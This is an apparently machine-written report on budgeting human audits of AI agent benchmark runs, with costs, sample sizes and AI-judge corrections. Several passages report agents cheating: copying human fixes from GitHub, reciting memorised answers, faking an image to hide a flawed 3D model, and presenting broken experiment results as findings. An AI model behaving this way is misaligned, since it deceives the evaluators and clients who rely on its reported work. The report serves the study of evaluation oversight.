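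In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins says faults are much easier to find when you can compare the tests with a capable agent's best attempt. She believes the engineers who reviewed the tasks in 2026 could see such attempts, which would have given them an advantage besides their numbers, since annotators in 2024 had to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject. Watkins's colleague Mia Glaese, who worked on the original campaign, says that three reviews were necessary and that "maybe we should have done more".

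Brand and Denain had also used agents' failures to look for faulty tasks. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that all five of the best submissions had failed, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% is well above that range, probably because its reviewers started from a larger set of tasks and found faults in a higher share of them.

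Reviewing only the tasks that agents fail also saves money. Six reviews for each of the 138 tasks make 828 reviews. If each review took half an hour at $75 an hour, they would take 414 hours and cost about $31,000, compared with about $112,000 for six reviews of all 500 tasks. The actual reviews may have taken longer, since OpenAI describes them as a deeper investigation, and the estimate excludes the second team's time.

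### Why OpenAI stopped using the scores

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But some models were passing tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which isn't specified in the issue, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

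Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce official fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. For now, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks.

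OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. For its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and OpenAI escalated their disagreements for further investigation. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34% of the public tasks.

OpenAI also had AI agents investigate the same 286 tasks. The agents could run the tests and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task, which led to 200 being classed as broken. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, which suggests that automated review has become much more useful since SPICE.

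The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. An evaluator who relied on the agents alone would have missed many of the tasks where a passing score is the weakest evidence of a correct fix.

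## How long it takes to judge a finished agent run

Annotators check a task once, but auditors must review each run separately. The time per run depends on what the auditor wants to know. A score check tests whether the automatic score is right and usually requires only the agent's final output. A cheating check tests whether the agent earned the score fairly and also requires the transcript. In an acceptance review, someone decides whether a professional would accept the work, which requires opening it, running it and trying to use it.

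### Checking the score

Suppose an agent has finished the CUDA task, which takes people eight hours, and the scoring code reports a 34-fold speed-up. The auditor can check this by running the agent's program and the original on market data the agent never saw. If both programs make the same trades and the agent's is still more than 30 times faster, the pass is probably correct. Most of the check consists of running the programs, and the auditor doesn't need to understand the kernels.

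If the scoring code reports a failure, the auditor starts with the error message. A crash over a function name that the task never mentioned, as in the pylint example, suggests that the test is faulty, while trades that differ from those of the original program suggest a fault in the agent's code.

These checks are quick because the original program supplies the right answers. Many open-source issues have a similar reference, because a developer has already fixed them. When METR's staff reviewed agents' code in 2025, they had the human fix on hand. Without a reference solution, the auditor may have to work out the right answer, which can be most of the task.

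### Checking for cheating

Fresh data would expose stored answers but not a copied solution, because copied code works. It would also pass a score check, but the transcript shows where the code came from. In METR's 2025 study of 18 open-source issues, the agent several times found the human developer's fix on GitHub, where both projects are public.

METR excluded those runs, then checked every other run on the same issues by hand and found a few more. Auditors can do the same. If an agent cheats on one run of a task, its other runs of that task are the best place to look next, because they offered the same opportunity to cheat.

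Task design can make some kinds of cheating so hard that auditors have little to look for. METR's agent never saw the tests, so it could hardly have written code that worked only for them, and the reviewers confirmed that it hadn't.

At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word transcript takes nearly seven hours to read, almost as long as a person needs for the whole CUDA task. Auditors therefore search long transcripts for suspicious passages and read those. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. If a search narrows the transcript to 2,000 words, the auditor can read them in eight minutes but must rely on the search to have missed nothing.

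### Deciding whether a professional would accept the work

Acceptance reviews take the most judgement, and two good reviewers may disagree. METR (2026) tried to make these reviews realistic in its study of maintainers, which covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

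Of the 296 AI-written changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers couldn't use their projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the reviews more lenient than usual. For each change, the maintainers chose whether to accept it, gave their main reason if they didn't, and rated its progress towards being ready to merge.

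Those ratings help separate the maintainers' strictness from real faults in the code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes but rated them, on average, 90% of the way to being ready. METR corrects for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR also tried counting every change rated above 80% as a pass, a threshold that about 85% of the human changes met. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about the final details can't explain most of the gap.

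Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers the gap reliable, but it considers the horizons themselves unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

The gap also varied by project. After adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 18 percentage points below the tests' in scikit-learn and 43 points below in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so part of that difference may come from one person's standards. An evaluator can estimate a reviewer's strictness by mixing in human work that the project has already accepted. METR included 47 such changes, which added 16% to the number of reviews. That is a reasonable amount of extra work to help interpret rejections.

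Other kinds of work can be harder to open than code. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and jewellery designs. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model in the right software and inspecting its geometry, which requires a licence for the software and someone who knows how to use it.

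A written list of criteria makes such reviews more consistent. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a benchmark of 322 completed client jobs, for which Upwork had expert freelancers write 5 to 20 acceptance criteria per job and mark each one as critical or optional. Like annotation, writing the list happens once per job, but someone still has to check every submission against every criterion.

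### What reviewers have timed

METR's maintainers recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would have needed to write the change from scratch. Anyone budgeting an audit needs both figures, but METR's write-up includes neither.

In the 2025 study, METR's staff instead estimated how long it would take to make the 15 changes they reviewed ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes. The four changes that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average, and at least 15 minutes each, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on these issues, so even code that passed the tests would need about a third of that time in further work. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them hadn't written the original fixes. METR doesn't report how long the reviews took.

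Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has graded agents on tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a list of criteria based on what Epoch expects of its employees, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria.

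When a model scores 65%, a person may have more than 35% of the work left to do, because the model may have met the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues judge that Epoch would have rejected the models' work on each of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. They removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

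Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation takes more work than most benchmarks, but don't report the hours. Grading all 66 submissions (six models on 11 tasks) once would take 33 hours at half an hour each, or 132 hours at two hours each. Without the actual times, another organisation can't tell which estimate is closer.

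The closest available timing comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who tried in February 2026 to get AI agents to do three of his own tasks unaided. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying on each task. All the attempts failed, and he analysed where the agents fell short. Ho knew the work well and spent part of his time running the agents, so his figures are a poor guide to how long an outside auditor would need.

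In METR's November update, staff scored AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Yet Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both verdicts can be right if a design can be competent but not something METR would want to use. Scoring a design means judging whether it would measure the right thing and how an agent might get round it. No test can settle that, and Newsroom America doesn't report how long the scoring took.

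In another task in the update, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The subject is just as open-ended, but scoring the models' answers should take much less work. If people have already rated the arguments, a program can compare each new model's ratings with theirs.

The table gathers the verdicts and times from these exercises. A dash means that the source gives no time for the judging.

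| Source | Work judged | Judges | Accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 15 code changes | METR staff | None | 42 minutes to repair (estimate) |
| METR, March 2026 | 265 code changes that passed tests | 4 maintainers | About half, after adjustment | – |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 3 research tasks | 1 researcher | None | 30–60 minutes, including work with the agents |
| Hong and colleagues, October 2026 | 6 models on 11 office tasks | Epoch staff | None as submitted | – |
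| The Decoder, July 2026 | Up to 240 freelance projects per model | Center for AI Safety evaluators | 16.1% for the best model | – |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | AI evaluations designed by models | METR staff | None considered useful | – |

Even with enough money, a short testing period can limit how many runs people can review. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the model on five tasks. One full-time reviewer could do at most 160 half-hour reviews in that period, and probably fewer, because each run has to finish before it can be reviewed.

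### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Companies that use AI to write code have the same problem on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

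The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes with a reviewer's comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while the number they approved without commenting doubled. An evaluator who gives auditors twice as many runs in the same hours should expect a similar result, with twice as many verdicts but about the same number of careful ones.

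The company's code didn't obviously get worse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that lighter review was good enough there. But developers undo a change only when someone notices a fault, so the share of undone changes doesn't reflect the unnoticed faults that an auditor is looking for.

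He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes nights, meetings and waiting, so it can't be budgeted as extra labour.

Many AI-written changes get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-generated and human pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written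 changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for much of it.

Reviewers notice the extra work. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% considered them a major one.

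### Whether checking is cheaper than doing

Checking a finished run of the CUDA task almost certainly takes much less time than doing the task. The auditor has the original program as a reference, can measure the speed automatically and doesn't have to invent anything. Even a generous two hours for the score check and the cheating check would be a quarter of the eight hours that a successful baseliner needs. The difference is larger when compared with the work needed to get a new completion time, since failed attempts can raise the total to between 10 and 16 paid hours.

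The advantage is much smaller on short tasks. METR's 2025 figures allow a rough test, although METR didn't time the reviews. The maintainers took 78 minutes per issue on average, and the code that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repair. Using the agent's code therefore saves time only if the review takes less than 52 minutes. Across all 15 changes, repair averaged 42 minutes, which lowers the limit to 36 minutes.

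Suppose each review takes 31.5 minutes, as one label did in the SPICE campaign. Reviewing and repairing a change that passed the tests would then take about 58 minutes, saving 20 minutes. Across all 15 changes, the saving would be less than five minutes. A maintainer might review faster than the SPICE annotators, who didn't know the code. But the human fixes in METR's study averaged more than 500 lines, compared with 17 in its sample from SWE-bench Verified, so there was much more to read.

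An evaluator can judge a run without repairing it. The review alone would take 31.5 minutes, or 40% of the time the maintainers took to do the work. That makes reviewing about 2.5 times faster than doing the work, well short of a tenfold saving.

Judging a run can take as long as doing the task, or longer, when the auditor doesn't know the code. METR's contractors needed about 80 minutes more than its maintainers on small issues, mostly to learn the code. If an outside auditor needs the same extra time, auditing a 20-minute fix takes at least four times as long as a maintainer needs to write it. But the auditor needs most of that extra time only once. If the auditor judges six runs of the same task, the 80 minutes average out to about 13 per run, so one auditor should judge all the runs of a task.

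When an auditor judges several attempts at the same task, earlier attempts might influence their view of later ones. METR's maintainers saw several models' attempts at the same issue, so METR checked for this and found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they went on.

Work that looks right can take the longest to judge. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. To catch the mistake, a grader has to check the raw results and work out why so many are empty, which is close to analysing the experiment again. OpenAI's researchers have a similar difficulty with agents, whose apparently finished assignments can contain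 mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Auditing some open-ended work could cost as much as hiring a person to do it. The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. At the planning rate of $145 an hour, a one-hour review costs about a quarter of that, and a four-hour review costs nearly all of it. An evaluator may still think this worthwhile, because the aim is to find out what the agent can do, but a client who only wants the finished work, such as a floor plan, would do better to pay a freelancer.

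Runs by better agents may also take longer to audit. A reviewer can reject a run after finding one serious fault, but must check the whole run before accepting it. Suppose a rejection takes 10 minutes on average and an acceptance takes 40. On the same tasks, the average review would take 16 minutes if 20% of runs deserve acceptance and 34 minutes if 80% do.

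## Budgeting an audit

### The formula and its inputs

The cost of an audit is

cost = w × (n × k × t + k × c × a)

where n is the number of runs audited, k the number of reviewers per run, t the hours per review and w the hourly rate. The second term covers learning time: c is the number of codebases or other projects the runs come from, and a is the hours one reviewer needs to learn one of them. The formula assumes that the same k people review every run from a given project. If an evaluator splits a project among more people, each of them has to learn it.

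| Input | Where it comes from | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Runs audited (n) | The fault rate the evaluator wants to rule out | 60 to 300 |
| Reviewers per run (k) | How often reviewers disagree | 1 to 3 |
| Hours per review (t) | Annotation campaigns and a few small trials | 0.5 to 3 |
| Hourly rate (w) | Upwork pay data and METR's pay terms | $75 to $145 |
| Hours to learn a project (a) | SPICE's annotators and METR's contractors | 1.3 to 2 |

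The evaluator chooses n and k. Of the other inputs, review time is the least certain, with a sixfold range compared with a twofold range for pay. A pilot is the cheapest way to narrow the range for review time. Timing ten two-hour reviews costs $1,500 at $75 an hour and replaces a guess that could make the budget wrong by tens of thousands of dollars.

### How many runs to audit

A fault is whatever the audit is looking for, such as a passing score that the agent got by cheating. If an evaluator audits n randomly chosen runs and finds no faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all runs that are faulty is about 3/n. This bound is the share p at which n random runs would have a 5% chance of including no faulty one, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Sixty runs without a fault therefore give a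 bound of about 5%, and 300 give a bound of about 1%.

Whether it is worth paying to detect a cheating rate as low as 1% depends on the agent. In the Gray Swan results that TechRadar reports, several models had cheating rates of 10% or more. If an agent cheats on 10% of runs, a random sample of 30 will include at least one cheat 96% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of runs, a rate at which even a sample of 300 would include no cheats 9% of the time. Large samples are mainly useful for confirming that an agent's cheating rate is as low as it appears.

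The bound applies only to the set of runs the evaluator sampled from. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), so 300 runs on them would include about ten attempts at each. If an agent either always cheats on a task or never does, those 300 runs give only 31 independent observations of how it would behave on new tasks, and the bound for new tasks is about 9%. Adding tasks would lower that bound much more than adding runs per task.

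### When reviewers find faults

Each fault found raises the bound. The 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7 after one fault, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five, so for 300 runs the bounds are 1.6%, 2.1% and 3.5%. To claim a bound of 1% after finding one fault, the evaluator needs about 474 runs. They should choose the number of runs before starting, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will sometimes succeed by luck.

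When faults are common, the auditor's aim is to estimate their rate rather than rule them out, and this can take fewer runs. At a fault rate near 50%, 100 runs give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 300 runs give about 6.

A few hundred reviews were enough for METR's study of maintainers to measure the overall gap between test scores and scores based on maintainers' decisions, but not to establish whether the gap was growing. Across 265 changes that passed the tests, the maintainers' scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. Each model had only 30 to 63 of the reviewed changes, so the margin of error for a single model can be 12 to 18 points.

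### When reviewers miss faults

If reviewers catch only a share s of the faults, a clean audit of n runs gives a bound of 3/(n × s) on the fault rate. If they miss 30% of faults in an audit of 300 runs, the bound rises from 1% to 1.4%, and the evaluator would need 429 runs to bring it back to 1%.

Having a second reviewer check every run takes more reviews than having one reviewer check more runs. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, they would together catch 91%, so 330 runs would be enough. That makes 660 reviews, compared with 429 for a single reviewer. A single reviewer needs fewer reviews for any value of s, as long as more runs are available and the evaluator knows s.

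An evaluator can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by planting runs with known faults among the others. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted faults, they probably miss no more than about 14% of faults like those. METR mixed in human-written changes to measure the opposite error, how often reviewers reject good work. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of sound runs, 300 sound runs will produce about six false alarms, so a second person should confirm each flag before it counts as a fault.

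### When the audit concentrates on suspicious runs

Most evaluators prefer to spend reviewers' time on runs that look suspicious. This finds more faults per hour, but evaluators then have to weight the results.

Suppose a search picks out 100 suspicious runs from 1,000. Reviewers check all 100 and find 20 faults, then check a random 200 of the other 900 and find one. Dividing 21 faults by 300 reviews gives 7%, which is far too high. Each of the 200 runs represents 4.5 runs, so the fault found among them counts as 4.5. The estimated total is 24.5 faults in 1,000 runs, or about 2.5%.

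The estimate is still uncertain, because finding one fault in 200 runs that looked fine is compatible with a fault rate of up to 2.4% among all such runs, which would bring the overall rate to 4.1%. An evaluator who checked only the suspicious runs would have found 20 of the 21 faults with a third of the work, but would not know how many they had missed.

### Three hundred runs on eight-hour tasks

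The table prices an audit of 300 runs at $75 an hour, leaving out learning time.

| Time per run | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | $10,125 | $30,375 |
| 1 hour | $22,500 | $67,500 |
| 2 hours | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| 16 hours (redoing the task) | $360,000 | – |

The first row uses the estimated time per label for SWE-bench Verified, which is probably too low for eight-hour work. Annotators were judging small tasks and could see an accepted fix. Someone auditing an eight-hour run has to understand code that perhaps nobody has read, set up a computer that can run it, and search a long transcript. On the CUDA task, running the original program on fresh data could take up much of the 27 minutes.

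The one-hour row is the middle case, based on the upper end of the time that Anson Ho of Epoch AI spent on each of his research tasks. Ho knew the work well, so two hours is a safer estimate for an outsider. If reviewing took 40% of the task's length, as it might on the open-source issues METR studied in 2025, each review would take 3.2 hours and one reviewer would cost $72,000.

Having a person redo the task for every agent run would cost at most $360,000, at 16 paid hours per success, if at least half of the human attempts succeed. At a 30% success rate, with failures lasting the full eight hours, it would cost about $600,000. Few audits need this, because one human solution to a task, such as the CUDA task, can be used to judge all of the agent's attempts at it. Redoing each of METR's 31 long tasks once would cost $37,200. Someone would still have to look at the agent's runs, since a person's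 solution can't show whether the agent cheated.

Time spent learning the projects can add substantially to the cost of a cheap audit. If each of the 31 tasks were a separate project that took two hours to learn, the upper figure from Oliva and colleagues, one reviewer would spend 62 hours learning them. That would add $4,650, or 46%, to the cheapest budget in the table, but only 10% to the two-hour budget.

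At METR's rate of about $145 an hour, every figure nearly doubles, and having one reviewer spend two hours on each of 300 runs costs $87,000. Skilled reviewers may also be hard to find at short notice. METR reports that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The 300 reviews take 600 hours, so finishing them in two weeks would require eight people working full time.

### Longer tasks and the price of compute

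The budget for auditing 32-hour tasks depends on how review time grows with task length, which is even less certain than the review time itself. If an eight-hour task takes two hours to review, a 32-hour task might also take two hours, provided the auditor only needs to compare the output with a reference. The review might take four hours if the extra task time is mostly dead ends, which the auditor can skip. If the 32-hour task produces a large program in which every part could be wrong, the review might take eight hours.

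| Time per 32-hour run | One reviewer at $75 | One reviewer at $145 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $45,000 | $87,000 |
| 4 hours | $90,000 | $174,000 |
| 8 hours | $180,000 | $348,000 |
| 70 hours (redoing the task) | $1,575,000 | $3,045,000 |

The last row uses about 70 paid hours per success, as implied by the million-dollar forecast for baselining fifty such tasks. At $75 an hour, redoing each of the fifty tasks once, rather than all 300 runs, would cost about $260,000.

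A percentage of compute spending is a poor basis for an audit budget when runs are cheap, because reviewing them can cost more than running them. Suppose a run costs a tenth of what a person would earn for the same work at $75 an hour. The compute for 300 runs then costs $18,000 on eight-hour tasks and $72,000 on 32-hour tasks. For the eight-hour tasks, one reviewer spending two hours per run at the same hourly rate costs $45,000, or 2.5 times the compute. For the 32-hour tasks, one reviewer spending four hours per run costs $90,000, or 25% more than the compute.

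Some agent runs are much more expensive. In METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent could match human improvements at equal cost on budgets of up to $3,300. Three hundred runs at $3,300 each would cost $990,000, and reviewing each one for eight hours would add only 18%, so an evaluator who can afford such runs has little reason to skip the audit.

### Paying for fewer reviews

The simplest way to cut an audit's cost is to skip failed runs, as METR mostly did in its study of maintainers. If half of an agent's runs fail, this halves the cost. In a small check of failed changes, METR found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 issues, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and METR did not choose the changes at random. An evaluator using unscreened tests should review at least a sample of the failures.

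Having three people review every run is also wasteful. One person can review each run, with a second reviewing only the runs the first flags and a random sample of those the first approves. If the first reviewer flags 30 of 300 runs and the second also checks 30 approved ones, the total is 360 reviews. At two hours each, these cost $54,000, compared with $135,000 for three reviews of every run. The second reviewer adds 20% to the work, while Oliva and colleagues estimate that adding a moderator to settle disagreements between annotators would add 25%.

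METR also asked its maintainers to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10. An evaluator could use ratings like these to decide which other runs need a second opinion.

Project maintainers can be worth a higher hourly rate. An outsider who needs about 80 extra minutes to learn the code, as METR's contractors did, would spend 3.3 hours on a two-hour audit, so a maintainer would be cheaper at up to 67% more per hour. Over six such audits on the same project, the outsider learns the code only once and needs 13.3 hours rather than 12, which justifies a premium of only 11%. A maintainer is also more likely to notice when a change will break something elsewhere.

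Finding maintainers is harder than paying them. METR recruited by cold email and got four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Those three projects account for 19% of the benchmark's issues. For newly written tasks, the task's author could take the maintainer's role.

### Reusing baselines and reference solutions

A baseliner who succeeds at a task produces a working solution as well as a completion time. If the evaluator keeps that solution, auditors can compare every later agent's output with it at no extra cost. People completed every task in METR's first suite at least once, including those with no usable baseline, so an evaluator could feasibly keep a full set of reference solutions. Without them, the evaluator might have to pay the $37,200 to redo the 31 long tasks.

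Solutions, planted faults and notes on how earlier agents cheated stay useful for as long as the tasks do. METR notes that its January suite overlaps substantially with the previous one, so much of this material could carry over from one year's audits to the next.

However, a reference solution shows only one way to do the task. An auditor who rejects everything that differs from it will reject correct solutions, as the overly narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified do.

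Human times are less safe to reuse for budgeting. If an evaluator allows a quarter of each task's human time for a review, any error in the human time changes the audit budget by the same proportion. ErnestScribbler estimated that two people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, which could turn a two-hour allowance into 52 minutes or 4.6 hours.

### AI judges corrected by people

An AI model can review every run for a small fraction of what people charge, but its verdicts may be consistently too harsh or too lenient. The evaluator can measure this bias by having people review a random sample of the same runs, and then subtract it. The corrected estimate is

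fault rate = AI's rate on all runs + (people's rate on the sample − AI's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge reviews 1,000 runs and flags 80 (8%) as faulty. People review a random sample of 200 and find 10 faulty runs (5%). The AI flagged 12 of those 200 (6%), so it overestimated the fault rate in the sample by one percentage point. Subtracting that from 8% gives a corrected estimate of 7%, compared with 5% from the human reviews alone. The corrected estimate is higher because the AI flagged a smaller share of the sample than of all the runs, which suggests that the sample contained a smaller share of faulty runs than the full set.

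How much this saves depends on how often the AI and the people disagree about individual runs. Suppose that, of the 200 runs, the AI flags four that people approve and misses two that people flag. The standard error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the people's reviews alone. Getting the same precision without the AI would take about 280 human reviews, so the AI saves 80 reviews, or $12,000 at two hours each.

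When faults are rare, the method requires an AI that agrees closely with people. In this example, if the AI disagreed with people on more than about 5% of runs, including its verdicts would make the estimate less precise than using human reviews alone. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight when they match people's poorly. With the best possible weight, and an AI that reviews far more runs than people do, the share of human reviews saved is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and people's.

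If people accept half the runs and the AI wrongly accepts runs as often as it wrongly rejects them, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of runs on which the AI agrees with people. The table applies this formula to an audit that would otherwise need 300 human reviews.

| AI agrees with people | Correlation | Human reviews saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 12 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 87 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 192 |

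The first two rows correspond to results from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, a score needs to be about 10 points away from 50% to be clearly different from guessing, so Fable 5's result is borderline. An AI judge with its accuracy would save 12 reviews out of 300, which hardly justifies setting it up.

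A commenter on *TASTE* objects that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The criticism is reasonable, and a judge that ran code and checked facts might do better. Choosing between research proposals also depends more on taste than checking a CUDA program does. The results are therefore a warning about using AI judges for open-ended work, where human reviews are also the most expensive, but they are much weaker evidence about searching transcripts for cheating.

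Human auditors can use most of Baig and colleagues' method for getting researchers to agree. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and auditors can do the same if they record their original verdicts first. But the benchmark keeps only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. Auditors can't discard uncertain judgements, because the runs that leave them unsure may be the ones where the automatic score is wrong.

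The human sample also has to come from the runs the evaluator wants to judge. A correction measured on one model's runs may be wrong for the next model, which may cheat in ways the AI judge is worse at spotting. The evaluator therefore has to pay for a new human sample for each model.

### Signs of an underfunded audit

Readers of an audit can divide its total hours by the number of reviews. If the average is 27 minutes for eight-hour tasks, the reviewers probably checked much less than the audit's conclusions suggest. Review times should also vary. SPICE's annotators took 20 to 40 minutes per sample, even for the same kind of labelling. If reviews take equally long whether the task is a ten-minute fix or a day's work, the evaluator has probably set a time limit or a flat fee. Under a flat fee, reviewers earn the most by approving whatever they can't quickly fault.

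Another bad sign is that the audit doesn't report how often reviewers agreed. Having a second person review 30 runs at two hours each costs $4,500, or 10% of the single-reviewer budget, so skipping it saves little. Good studies sometimes do without a second review. METR split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers and had one maintainer for each of the other two projects, so it couldn't compare two people's verdicts on the same change. As a partial substitute, it used human-written changes to measure how strict the maintainers were.

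The most serious sign is that reviewers never ran the code. Nobody can confirm a 34-fold speed-up by reading a kernel. METR's maintainers couldn't run the tests and had to take METR's word that the changes had passed. That was reasonable in a study of whether passing code is good enough to merge, but in an audit of the automatic score, reviewers would be given the answer they are supposed to check. If a budget covers reviewers' pay but no computers for running the agent's work, the audit probably has this problem.
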